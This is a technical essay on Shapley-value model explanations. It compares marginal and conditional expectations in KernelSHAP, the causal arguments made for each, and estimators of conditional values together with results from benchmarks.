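Two R packages with KernelSHAP methods differ in whether they estimate a marginal or a conditional expectation. The first, shapr, estimates conditional expectations using the methods of Aas and colleagues. *The Kernel SHAP Method*, a guide to an older version, lists the "empirical" approach as the default. This approach gives more weight to training rows that resemble the row being explained on the known features. More recent shapr documentation includes an "independence" approach but marks it "not recommended". Like the SHAP package's default, this approach ignores the dependence between known and absent features.

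The second package, kernelshap, inserts the explicand's known values into every background row and averages the predictions, so it computes the marginal version. Version 0.9.0, released in July 2025, corrected an error in the kernel weights and added tests against the Python package. The error did not affect models whose interactions involve at most two features, because paired KernelSHAP is exact for those models regardless of the weights.

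No such correction would make kernelshap and shapr agree when features are dependent, because the two packages estimate different expectations.

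## The argument for marginal expectations

The 2017 SHAP paper treats the marginal expectation as an approximation of the conditional one, acceptable if the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectation is the right target however strongly the features depend on each other. In their view, explaining a prediction means determining how a program's output responds to its inputs, which requires setting the inputs instead of observing them.

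### Observing a value and setting it

Causal inference has a notation for this difference. $E[Y \mid X = x]$ is the average of $Y$ among cases where $X$ happens to equal $x$, while $E[Y \mid do(X = x)]$ is the average of $Y$ if someone makes $X$ equal $x$ in every case. Judea Pearl's *do-operator* relies on a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects and a rule produces each variable from its causes and random noise. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) defines $do(X = x)$ as replacing the rule for $X$ with the assignment $X = x$. This removes the arrows into $X$, since its usual causes no longer influence it, but keeps the arrows out of $X$, so the variables it affects can still change.

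Janzing and colleagues consider three features, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, that all affect $Y$ and share a hidden common cause. Observing $X_1 = x_1$ is a clue to the common cause, and therefore to $X_2$ and $X_3$ as well. The difference between $E[Y \mid X_1 = x_1]$ and $E[Y]$ then mixes the influence of $X_1$ with that of the other two. Setting $X_1$ cuts its link to the common cause, which gives

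$$E[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)] = \int E[Y \mid x_1, z]\, p(z)\, dz,$$

where $z$ stands for the values of $X_2$ and $X_3$ together. To get the observational average instead, we would replace $p(z)$ with $p(z \mid x_1)$. The intervention leaves the dependence between $X_2$ and $X_3$ alone, so they keep their joint distribution. This is how the marginal expectation treats absent features.

### From real features to program inputs

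The formula holds for this graph because $X_1$ has no effect on $X_2$ or $X_3$, but in other cases one feature may affect another, as a person's income may well affect their debt. To avoid having to know which features affect which, Janzing and colleagues distinguish the real features, $\tilde X_1, \dots, \tilde X_n$, from the program's inputs, $X_1, \dots, X_n$. Each input normally copies its real feature, so $X_j = \tilde X_j$, but the two play different causal roles.

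A program's inputs do not affect each other, whatever effects the real features may have on each other. For example, typing a different income into a loan program does not change the number in the debt field. Each input has one cause, its real feature, and one effect, the program's output.

Now set the inputs in a coalition $S$ to the explicand's values. This cuts the arrows from the real features in $S$ to their inputs. The other inputs still copy their real features, which the intervention hasn't touched, so they follow their ordinary joint distribution. The expected output is therefore

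$$E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

the marginal expectation. The derivation doesn't assume that the features are independent, and the only causal knowledge it needs is that a program's inputs determine its output. The output is also distinct from the outcome it predicts. A disease may cause the symptoms from which a program calculates the risk of disease, but inside the program the symptoms come first.

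On this account, a feature the program never reads should get no credit, and the marginal version gave none to the unused bit in the two-bit example. Janzing and colleagues conclude that SHAP's software was right where its stated theory was wrong, because the software "approximated" the conditional expectation with the marginal one, which was the correct target. They wanted to stop others from improving SHAP in the wrong direction, and give the conditional version of KernelSHAP by Aas and colleagues and the original TreeSHAP as examples, so they endorse only parts of the package. They also say that the 2016 paper on Quantitative Input Influence already contained all their ideas, at least implicitly, but came too early to discuss SHAP.

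### Axioms for the game and axioms for the model

Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion about conditional values without using causality. They ask whether the axioms that justify the Shapley value are still meaningful when the game comes from a model.

The null-player axiom guarantees zero attribution only to null players, those that add nothing to any coalition, and the two-bit example showed that a feature the model ignores need not be a null player. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* proves that an ignored feature is always a null player in the marginal game. For the conditional game, the proof requires the feature to be independent of all the others.

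In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is $f(x, y) = y^2$. Nearly all the data are split evenly between $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$, and the explicand $(5,5)$ is very rare. The prediction is 25 and the average prediction is about 2.5. Either feature's value is enough to identify the explicand, so the conditional method splits the difference equally and gives each feature a credit of 11.25, although the model does not depend on $x$. In their linear model of diabetes progression, which used only three of its ten features, all seven unused features also got non-zero conditional credits. In a fairness audit, such credits could make a model appear to use a protected attribute that it does not use.

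The converse of the guarantee for marginal values does not hold. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) points out that a zero Shapley value does not imply that the feature contributes nothing, since positive and negative contributions can cancel. An even simpler example is a linear model, in which a feature at its mean gets zero marginal credit however large its coefficient. An auditor who sees a zero for one person therefore can't conclude that the model ignores the feature.

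Conditional credits can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose $f(x, y) = 100x + y$, with $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ equally likely. Raising $y$ always raises the output, but the conditional credit of $y$ is 16.1 for the explicand $(1,0)$ and −7.9 for $(1,1)$. This happens because learning that $y = 0$ raises the expected output, since $x$ must then be 1, and $x$ matters far more to the prediction. The marginal credit of $y$ rises with $y$, from −0.67 for $(1,0)$ to 0.33 for $(1,1)$.

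### Does linearity fail?

Sundararajan and Najmi also report that conditional values violate linearity, which requires the credits for a sum of two models to be the sums of the credits for each. They add the model $x$ to the model $y^2$, with the same data and explicand. The credit for $y$ is 22.5 when $y^2$ is explained as a function of $y$ alone, and zero for the model $x$. For the sum of the two models, $y$ gets 13.25 rather than 22.5.

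This failure occurs only because each separate explanation drops the unused feature. If both features stay in both games, $y$ gets 11.25 from the model $y^2$ and 2 from the model $x$, because $y = 5$ implies $x = 5$. The total is 13.25, as linearity requires. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues prove in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (2021) that conditional values are always linear in the model for a fixed set of features.

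With marginal values, we can explain each tree in a forest using only the features it splits on, and then add up the credits. This shortcut fails with conditional values, because each tree's explanation must also include every feature that carries information about the ones it splits on. Sundararajan and Najmi saw large failures of linearity in a diabetes model with only two shallow trees, and this shortcut is probably the reason.

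### Unique values and smoothing

Their remaining criticism is that conditional values computed from raw rows give every feature equal credit when no other row shares any of the explicand's values. Adding slight noise to every feature is enough to cause this. In the diabetes data, sex and body mass index got different credits, but they would get identical ones after such noise was added.

Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting a row as a match if it was within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the explicand on each known feature. This reduced sensitivity to noise, but the credits changed with the chosen tolerance, and Sundararajan and Najmi saw no clear way to choose it.

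This objection is weaker than the one about ignored features, which still get credit even if we know the distribution exactly. It applies to conditional expectations computed from raw rows, not to the conditional expectation itself, which is well behaved for normally distributed features, for example. But anyone who wants conditional values from continuous data has to choose a way to smooth or model the distribution, and the explanation depends partly on that choice.

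### The case for a single baseline

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer comparing the explicand with a single baseline, a method they call BShap, to using the marginal expectation. One advantage is that the user can choose a baseline that suits the purpose. For example, a rejected loan applicant can do something about a missing diploma but not about their age. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets no credit, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. When no baseline is an obvious choice, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over random ones, which gives the marginal version.

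One objection to averaging over a distribution is that it can break symmetry. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each of which is either 1 or 2. The first is 2 with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. When the input being explained is $(2,2)$, the first feature gets a credit of 0.1 and the second gets 0.9, although the model treats them alike and their values are equal. Against a baseline of $(1,1)$, each feature would get 1.

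Janzing and colleagues reply that the value further from its mean should get more credit, as in the removal-firm example. They add that if a value were equal to its mean, we would certainly say that it contributed nothing to the deviation. The result also does not break the symmetry axiom for games, because the two players are not interchangeable. Knowing only the first feature gives an expected output of 3.1, while knowing only the second gives 3.9.

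The reply seems right, because BShap also returns 0.1 and 0.9 when the baseline is the feature means, 1.9 and 1.1. Sundararajan and Najmi would not count this as a violation of their axiom, which applies only when the two baseline values are equal. The objection therefore depends on whether a difference in distributions can justify unequal credit, as a difference in baselines can. It does not favor either marginal or conditional values, which are identical here because the features are independent.

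### Experiments with a built-in answer

Janzing and colleagues also tested the two versions numerically. They used linear models, $f(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j \alpha_j x_j$, and took the true contribution of feature $j$ to be

$$\alpha_j\left(x_j - E[X_j]\right).$$

They computed marginal values with SHAP's KernelExplainer and conditional values with the methods in the R package shapr, and recorded how far each was from this truth.

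Two of the experiments used normally distributed features with random covariances. One had three features, including one with a coefficient of zero, and the other had ten, including three with coefficients of zero. Both had 1,000 runs, each with a new random model and explicand. The third experiment used smartphone sensor data on human activity, with 561 features and 10,299 samples. Each of its 1,000 runs used four randomly chosen features and trained a linear model to predict one of them from the other three.

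The marginal values were necessarily closer to the "true" contributions in all three experiments, because those contributions were calculated with the Linear SHAP formula, which gives the exact marginal Shapley values of a linear model even if the features are dependent. The only error in the marginal version is sampling error in the estimated means. Features with a coefficient of zero don't have this error, which is why their results were the most precise.

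The conditional version, meanwhile, was estimating something else. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the difference for a linear model with two features that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. With coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the conditional credit of the first feature is

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\left(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2\right).$$

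In the experiments, the whole second term would count as error, and no amount of data would remove it. Aas and colleagues had run the reverse test, with conditional Shapley values as the truth, and the marginal version did worse. Neither result can show which definition is right, because each test assumes one of them.

An example from Miroshnikov and colleagues makes it less obvious that coefficient times deviation is the correct answer for a linear model. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be almost equal, with means of zero, and compare the models $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $2x_1 + x_3$. On real data, their predictions are almost identical. For the explicand $(1,1,1)$, the marginal credits are 1, 1 and 1 for the first model and 2, 0 and 1 for the second, while the conditional credits are close to 1, 1 and 1 for both. Someone debugging the code would want to see the difference between the models, but someone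 using them to study the data would probably see it as an accident of training.

### If the question is about the world

The derivation of the marginal expectation concerns changes to a program's inputs. A person deciding what to change in the world also has to consider how real features affect each other. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) accept that explanations should use the do-operator, but apply it to the real features instead of the program's inputs. Their value function is still $E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, but the absent features now change if a known feature causes them. The expectation reduces to the marginal one only if no known feature affects an absent one.

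They compare four causal structures that produce the same data. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = \beta x_2$, both features have mean zero, and the expected value of $X_2$ given $x_1$ is $\alpha x_1$. The table shows the credit that $x_1$ gets.

| Causal structure | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ causes X₂ | 0 | αβx₁/2 | αβx₁/2 |
| X₂ causes X₁ | 0 | αβx₁/2 | 0 |
| Hidden common cause | 0 | αβx₁/2 | 0 |
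| Each causes the other | 0 | αβx₁/2 | αβx₁/2 |

Marginal and conditional values each match the causal values in two rows. Neither depends on the causal structure, so any match is coincidental.

Marginal values capture only direct effects. Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature but not season, although season affects temperature. A 13-degree day in autumn and one in winter get identical marginal explanations, even though 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter. In a version with invented numbers, each degree adds 100 rentals, and the average temperature is 12 degrees over the year, 15 in autumn and 5 in winter. On both days, the marginal credits are 0 for season and 100 for temperature. The causal credits, which include indirect effects, are 150 for season and −50 for temperature in autumn, and −350 and 450 in winter.

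Parafita and colleagues give an example where both of the usual versions go wrong. Age affects an employee's education and seniority, education affects seniority, and only education and seniority affect salary directly. All four variables are binary. Their equations put the probability of a high salary at 0.90 for an older, educated, senior employee, compared with 0.39 on average. The exact credits for this employee are:

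| | Age | Education | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0.313 | 0.195 |
| Conditional | 0.115 | 0.207 | 0.185 |
| Causal | 0.141 | 0.256 | 0.111 |

The marginal version assigns age zero credit because the salary formula doesn't use it. The conditional version gives age some credit, but it also treats a known education level as evidence about age, even though giving someone a degree wouldn't change their age.

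Replacing marginal values with causal ones requires someone to supply causal information about the features. Heskes and colleagues' method can work with a partial ordering of the features, Parafita and colleagues' method needs the full causal graph, and Janzing and colleagues' version needs neither.

Causal values of this kind still explain a model, and a good model can use a feature that has no effect on the outcome. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) describe patients who eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise blood glucose, so an accurate model must adjust the reading for the meal. In their example, a reading of 135 should give a 66% probability of diabetes after 60 grams of carbohydrate, but only 7% after 80 grams. The larger breakfast therefore gets a negative marginal credit, which describes the model correctly but does not mean that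 a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe find that the causal values of Heskes and colleagues also give breakfast a negative credit here.

Under what conditions does changing a program's input reveal a real cause? Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, answer this for a simpler quantity than the Shapley value. They switch one binary feature from 0 to 1, hold the others fixed, and average the change in the prediction over the data. They prove that this average is non-zero for exactly the direct causes of the outcome if four conditions hold:

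- The dataset includes every relevant variable.
- No feature is an effect of the outcome.
- The independences in the data are exactly those that the causal graph implies.
- The model reproduces the true conditional probabilities.

The breakfast model fails the second condition because glucose is an effect of diabetes. A model that predicts drownings from ice-cream sales but omits the weather fails the first. Even if all four conditions hold, the result covers only direct causes, so age would still receive an attribution of zero in the salary example.

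### The 2024 causal analysis

Rozenfeld's paper extends the causal argument to the conditional version and reaches a harsher conclusion than Janzing and colleagues did. The analysis starts from a variant of causal Shapley values that always adds causes before their effects. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$, the credits are

$$\phi_1 = v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset), \qquad \phi_2 = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}),$$

where $v$ is the conditional expectation. If $X_2$ causes $X_1$, the order is reversed. The average of the two sets of credits is the conditional Shapley value.

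Rozenfeld takes this to mean that the conditional version assumes a causal link between any two correlated features, with a direction that depends on which feature is known, and averages the results. This would treat correlation as causation, so Rozenfeld calls the approach fundamentally unsound and recommends the marginal version.

The algebra supports only a weaker claim, because the Shapley value with two features is by definition the average over the two orders of arrival, so the same identity holds for any value function, including the marginal one. The identity also depends on which causal values we average. The version in the table of four causal structures uses both orders and gives $x_1$ a credit of $\alpha\beta x_1/2$ for one arrow and 0 for the other. The average is $\alpha\beta x_1/4$, halfway between the marginal and conditional credits.

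Rozenfeld's objection depends on how people interpret the credits. Someone who reads a conditional credit as the effect of setting a feature is confusing correlation with causation, as the table shows for a hidden common cause. But a conditional credit can also describe how learning a feature's value changes the expected prediction, which does not require one feature to cause another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls this the natural quantity for predictive importance under the observed data distribution. The causal argument gives no reason to reject this use of conditional credits.

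Rozenfeld also admits that the marginal version can run a model on impossible inputs, such as a child under 16 with a driving licence, but sees this as a practical problem that users can often at least partly fix.

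## The argument for conditional expectations and how they are estimated

Rozenfeld treats impossible inputs as a practical problem with the marginal expectation. Supporters of the conditional expectation think these inputs undermine the explanation itself, because nobody fitted or tested the model on them.

### Inputs that cannot exist

One dataset in this literature records 4,177 abalone, a kind of shellfish. A model predicts each animal's age from measurements that include its total weight and shell weight. Suppose the explicand weighs 50 grams and only its total weight is known. The marginal expectation takes the shell weight from other abalone, some of which have 100-gram shells. The model then predicts the age of an animal whose shell is heavier than the whole animal. A model can behave differently on such inputs than on real data, so an explanation that relies on them can mislead.

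This is Aas and colleagues' main objection to KernelSHAP. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in their paper on the R package *shapr*, add that the model's output for such inputs "holds little practical relevance". The problem grows as the features become more strongly dependent. In the abalone data, every pair of continuous measurements has a correlation above 0.775, so a large share of the hybrids are implausible.

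Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) compare marginal and conditional explanations for images of handwritten digits in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The marginal expectation keeps the known pixels of a digit and fills in the rest from other digits, which often produces a jumble. Their network classified 98% of real digits correctly, but in the marginal calculation a pixel made little difference until most of the image was known. The conditional explanations followed the pen strokes more clearly, which makes them easier to read but not necessarily more accurate.

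### A test with a built-in explanation

Frye and colleagues also tested the two versions on a problem for which they had chosen the right explanation in advance. They generated 10,000 rows with 20 features each. In 99% of the rows, every feature is a noisy copy of one hidden bit, so the values are all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features copy the opposite bit. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for detecting outliers, classified every row correctly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features got the five largest credits.

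A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level, and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often at every level. To see why, take an outlier whose first five features are near 1 and whose other features are near 0, and suppose only features 6 to 10 are known. About half the background rows have values near 1 everywhere. The marginal expectation puts the five known values near 0 into these rows, which creates new outliers even though the known values are ordinary together. The conditional expectation fills in the unknown features with values near 0, because nearly every row that matches the known features is near 0 everywhere.

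Both calculations used the true distribution of the data instead of an estimate. This makes the test better evidence about which target to choose than a test that assumes conditional Shapley values are correct. But the test's built-in answer is about which features make a row unusual in the data. The marginal credits still correctly describe how the forest responds to its inputs, including the hybrids.

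### Models that agree on real data

Two models that agree on every real input always have the same conditional Shapley values, but their marginal Shapley values can differ, as with the earlier pair of linear models.

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than \$50,000. They then trained a second version to stop responding to the field for sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data and had the same accuracy. Averaged over the data, the marginal value of sex was zero for the second network. The conditional values were similar for both networks, because other fields can reveal a person's sex. The zero correctly shows that the second network doesn't use the field for sex, but someone could easily take it to mean that the network's predictions no longer vary with sex.

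If a model is very good, its conditional values also describe the data. Suppose $f(x)$ is the true probability of an outcome $y$ given all the features. Averaging it over the absent features, given the known ones, yields

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\left[p(y \mid X) \mid X_S = x_S\right] = p(y \mid x_S),$$

the true probability given the known features alone. A feature's credit then measures how much it helps to predict the outcome.

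Frye and colleagues checked this with a random forest that predicts whether people have taken LSD from whether they have taken ten other drugs. They trained 1,024 more forests, one for each coalition of features, and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results matched the conditional values of the original forest. This supports using conditional values to study the data, but it is weaker support for using them to study a particular model, because the explanation hardly changed when other models replaced the original.

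In another example from Frye and colleagues, the features are disease severity and treatment intensity, and the outcome is death. Severely ill patients get more treatment, so treatment goes with higher mortality overall, but at any given severity it slightly lowers the risk. They averaged the credits over the data to measure how much each feature contributes to the model's accuracy. The marginal version gave treatment a negative value, which misleadingly suggests that this feature makes the model less accurate. However, the sign correctly reflects that the model predicts fewer deaths when treatment rises and severity stays the same.

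### Drawing the absent features from a conditional distribution

The estimators below all keep KernelSHAP's choice of coalitions and its final regression. Some change the values substituted for the absent features, and others skip the substitution and predict $v(S)$ directly.

The simplest approach assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution with means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$, both estimated from the training data. Given the known features, the absent ones are then also normally distributed. Let $G = \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$, which holds the coefficients of a linear regression of the absent features on the known ones. The mean and covariance are

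$$E[X_{\bar S} \mid x_S] = \mu_{\bar S} + G\,(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}[X_{\bar S} \mid x_S] = \Sigma_{\bar S \bar S} - G\,\Sigma_{S \bar S}.$$

The subscripts indicate the blocks of $\Sigma$ for the known and absent features. The program draws many sets of absent values from this distribution, combines each with the explicand's known values, and averages the model's outputs. In the product example, both features had mean 1 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Given $x_1 = 3$, the formulas give $x_2$ a mean of $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$ and a variance of 0.75. The average of $3x_2$ is then 6, the conditional worth calculated earlier.

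If features are skewed or heavy-tailed, a *Gaussian copula* may fit better. It keeps each feature's distribution and uses the normal distribution only for the dependence between features. The program first replaces each value with the standard normal value at the same percentile, so a value at the 97.7th percentile becomes 2. It then draws the absent features with the formulas above and converts them back to their original scales.

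The copula still misses some kinds of dependence. In the earlier example with $x_2 = x_1^2$, the converted features have zero correlation, so $x_1$ would receive no credit under the copula, as with LinearExplainer's Impute masker.

Aas and colleagues also propose a method that assumes no particular distribution. It reuses KernelSHAP's background rows but gives more weight to those that resemble the explicand:

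1. Measure the distance between the explicand and each training row $x^{i}$ on the known features,
$$D_S(x, x^i) = \sqrt{\frac{(x_S - x_S^i)^\top\, \Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - x_S^i)}{|S|}}.$$
2. Give the row the weight $\exp\left(-D_S^2/2\sigma^2\right)$.
3. Keep the rows with the largest weights until they account for, say, 90% of the total.
4. Splice the explicand's known values into these rows, run the model, and take the weighted average of the outputs.

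The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how similar a row has to be. With one known feature and $\sigma = 0.1$, a row 0.1 standard deviations away gets a weight of 0.61, and a row 0.3 standard deviations away gets 0.01. A very large $\sigma$ gives every row the same weight, which brings back the marginal expectation, while a very small one leaves too few rows for a stable average. The method also works poorly when many features are known, because few rows then resemble the explicand on all of them. Aas and colleagues therefore use similar rows only for coalitions of up to three features, and the normal distribution or the copula for larger ones.

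Conditional inference trees are another way to choose similar rows. For each coalition, the program grows a tree that splits the training data on the known features, using significance tests to choose features associated with the absent ones. It then takes the absent values from the training rows in the explicand's leaf. This also works for categorical features, but it needs a separate tree for almost every coalition.

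Generative neural networks avoid this. VAEAC, a variational autoencoder, learns to fill in randomly hidden features, so a single network can handle every coalition. Frye and colleagues' generative method works similarly. One part of the network compresses complete rows into a short code, and another turns codes back into rows. A third part takes only the known features as input and learns to produce the codes that the complete row would have. To fill in the absent features, the program draws a code from the third part and decodes it.

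### Predicting the worths directly

The conditional expectation is the prediction with the smallest mean squared error. A regression that predicts the model's output from the features in $S$ alone therefore estimates $v(S)$. Its training targets are the model's own predictions for real rows, so the model never has to be run on a hybrid. The sampling methods can't guarantee realistic inputs. For example, a normal distribution fitted to the abalone data can produce a shell heavier than the whole animal.

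The separate regression approach trains one regression for each coalition, or $2^M - 2$ in total, since the empty and full coalitions don't need one. A *surrogate* is a single regression for all of these coalitions. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) trains one by copying each training row once for each of these coalitions. Each copy has its absent features set to zero and includes one extra bit per feature to mark whether that feature is absent. Without these bits, the surrogate couldn't distinguish an absent feature from one whose value is really zero. A dataset of 1,000 rows grows to 254,000 rows with eight features and to more than 65 million with 16.

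Frye and colleagues avoid building this large table. Each time they train their neural network on a row, they choose a coalition at random and replace the absent features' values with a number that never occurs in the data, such as −1. With either surrogate, KernelSHAP hides the explicand's absent features as they were hidden in training and uses the surrogate's prediction as $v(S)$.

### The simulations of Aas and colleagues

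Aas and colleagues measured the accuracy of these estimates on data simulated from known distributions, for which they could calculate the conditional Shapley values by numerical integration or extensive sampling. For each setting, they generated ten training sets of 2,000 rows, fitted a model to each, and explained 100 new predictions per model. They evaluated every coalition, so the errors came only from the estimates of $v(S)$.

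With three normally distributed features and a linear model, every conditional method was more accurate than ordinary KernelSHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The normal distribution generally did best in this setting. When the data formed two clusters far apart, the method based on similar rows did better. In the hardest setting, with ten skewed and heavy-tailed features and an XGBoost model, the mean absolute errors were:

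| Estimate of v(S) | Error |
|---|---|
| All background rows (ordinary KernelSHAP) | 1.182 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Normal distribution | 0.377 |
| Similar rows | 0.307 |
| Similar rows, with the copula for larger coalitions | 0.236 |
| Similar rows, with the normal distribution for larger coalitions | 0.199 |

These simulations treat the conditional Shapley values as the truth, so the figures measure how well each method estimates those values, not whether they are the right target. Someone who wanted marginal values would attribute most of KernelSHAP's "error" to the difference in definition.

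Aas and colleagues also explained predictions of mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under the combined method lowered it most under KernelSHAP. The choice of method can therefore reverse an explanation, although the true values for real customers are not known.

### Later comparisons

Olsen and colleagues compared many more estimators on simulated data with eight features. When the data were normally distributed, methods that assumed a normal distribution were usually the most accurate. When the data were skewed and heavy-tailed, assuming a normal distribution worked less well, and VAEAC was generally second only to a method that assumed the correct distribution. At high correlations, separate regressions improved relative to the other methods. The marginal version was often the worst when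 features were strongly dependent, but did relatively better with only 100 training rows, which are too few to model the dependence well.

The methods also differ in how their computing time is split between training and explanation. In one experiment, modeling the features with a normal distribution required no training time, but explaining 250 predictions took about 37 minutes, mostly because the prediction model had to be run nearly 16 million times. Separate regressions took under two minutes to train and less than a second to explain all 250 predictions. But a model of the feature distribution can be reused for any prediction model trained on the same data, while the regressions work for only one.

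For real data, where the true worths are unknown, Olsen and colleagues used a score proposed by Frye and colleagues. It is the mean squared difference between the estimated worth $\hat v(S)$ and the full prediction $f(x)$, averaged over coalitions and test rows. This works because

$$E\left[(f - \hat v)^2\right] = E\left[(v - \hat v)^2\right] + E\left[(f - v)^2\right],$$

where $v$ is the true conditional worth. The last term doesn't depend on the estimator, so a lower score means more accurate worths.

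*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* repeated the comparison with TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN takes a training set as part of its input and makes predictions without retraining, so a separate regression for each coalition takes much less computation. The table shows the scores for some of the methods.

| Method | Abalone | Diabetes | Wine | Census income |
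|---|---|---|---|---|
| All background rows (marginal) | 8.68 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Normal distribution | 1.35 | 0.127 | 0.118 | n/a |
| Similar rows | 1.54 | 0.143 | 0.088 | n/a |
| VAEAC | 1.18 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate random forests | 1.24 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Surrogate network of Frye and colleagues | 1.24 | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.085 |
| TabPFN, separate regressions | 1.14 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

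The gap between the marginal version and the rest was largest on the abalone dataset, whose features are the most strongly correlated. TabPFN had the best score on the first two datasets, where the models being explained are smooth. Tree-based regressions did better on wine and census income, where the models are made of trees. Olsen and colleagues had already recommended choosing a regression that resembles the model. The TabPFN paper calls the method's shortfall on these two datasets slight, but on wine TabPFN's best score was closer to the marginal version's than to the random forests'.

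In Olsen and colleagues' tests, the surrogate network of Frye and colleagues did worse than the marginal version on two of the four datasets. It had been the best method in Frye and colleagues' own experiments. On the LSD data, where they could calculate the lowest possible score (0.0436), the surrogate scored 0.0441, their generative method 0.0536 and the marginal version 0.0634. The difference between the two studies may partly reflect tuning. Frye and colleagues tuned their network for each dataset, whereas Olsen and colleagues skipped this step on real data to save time.

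### Credit for features the model doesn't read

Better estimates don't answer the objection that conditional values give credit to features the model ignores. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) works out this credit for a classifier $g(B)$ that uses one feature of a file, $B$, and ignores another, $R$. Once $B$ is known, $R$ adds nothing, so its conditional credit is

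$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E[g(B) \mid R = r] - E[g(B)]\right).$$

Suppose $g(B) = B$, and $B = 1$ in half of all files and in 80% of files with $R = 1$. In a file with $R = 1$, $R$ then gets a credit of 0.15. If the 80% falls to 20% in a later dataset, the credit becomes −0.15 for the same file and classifier.

The usual defence is that conditional values measure what *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), quoting earlier work by Jethani and colleagues, describes as "the model's dependence on the information communicated by each feature". On this reading, the sign should change, because $R = 1$ used to suggest that the classifier's output would be high and now suggests that it will be low. The defence is consistent, but accepting it means no longer using the credits to find out which features the program reads.

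With conditional expectations, the credits also depend on which unused features are included. Suppose a model returns $x_1$ and the dataset contains $k$ identical columns, including $x_1$. Whichever of these columns is added first gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives each column a share of $1/k$. Marginal values give all the credit to $x_1$, however many copies there are.

Aas and colleagues suggest grouping dependent features and reporting the sum of each group's credits. This helps with copies of a single feature but does not always remove their effect on the credits. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x_1x_2$, with two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the explicand is $(1,1)$. Each feature gets a credit of 0.375. If we add a copy of $x_1$, the credit for $x_2$ rises to 0.417, and the two copies together get 0.333. This happens because $x_2$ is now more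 likely to be added after the value of $x_1$ is known, when it contributes more. Treating the two copies as a single player when computing the credits would restore the original values.

### Cost and hidden errors

Modelling so many conditional distributions can take a lot of computing time. To explain 162 predictions from the census income data, with 14 features, the marginal version took 1 hour and 11 minutes of processor time, VAEAC took five and a half days, and the separate random forests took 98 days. TabPFN took about three days on a graphics processor with its most accurate settings, and 11 hours for a version that was nearly as accurate. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) also identifies the $2^M$ subsets as the obstacle when there are many features. Olsen and colleagues and the TabPFN paper used datasets with at most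 14 features, so their rankings may not hold with hundreds. Frye and colleagues, however, tested their methods on images of handwritten digits, which have hundreds of pixels, and their surrogate scored 0.012, compared with 0.026 for their generative method and 0.045 for the marginal version.

A user may also have no sign that an estimate is poor. Conditional methods inherit the errors of whatever they use to model the feature distribution, as *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out. If someone assumes a normal distribution for data that don't follow one, drawing more samples won't correct the mistake. Checking that the credits add up won't reveal it, because their sum depends only on the worths of the empty and full coalitions, which don't require a conditional model.

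The score used for real data can rank methods, but it can't show whether even the best one is accurate, because the lowest possible score is usually unknown. It also measures errors in the worths, and these errors can partly cancel in the Shapley values. The score is still useful, because methods with low scores also tended to have accurate Shapley values in the simulations of Olsen and colleagues.

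The shapr package reports this score, along with a standard deviation for each credit. According to Jullum and colleagues, the standard deviation covers only the uncertainty from sampling coalitions, so it can be close to zero even if the conditional distributions are badly wrong. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops confidence intervals for conditional importance, but they apply to a feature's importance across a whole dataset, not to its credit in a single prediction.

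## Matching the expectation to the purpose of the explanation

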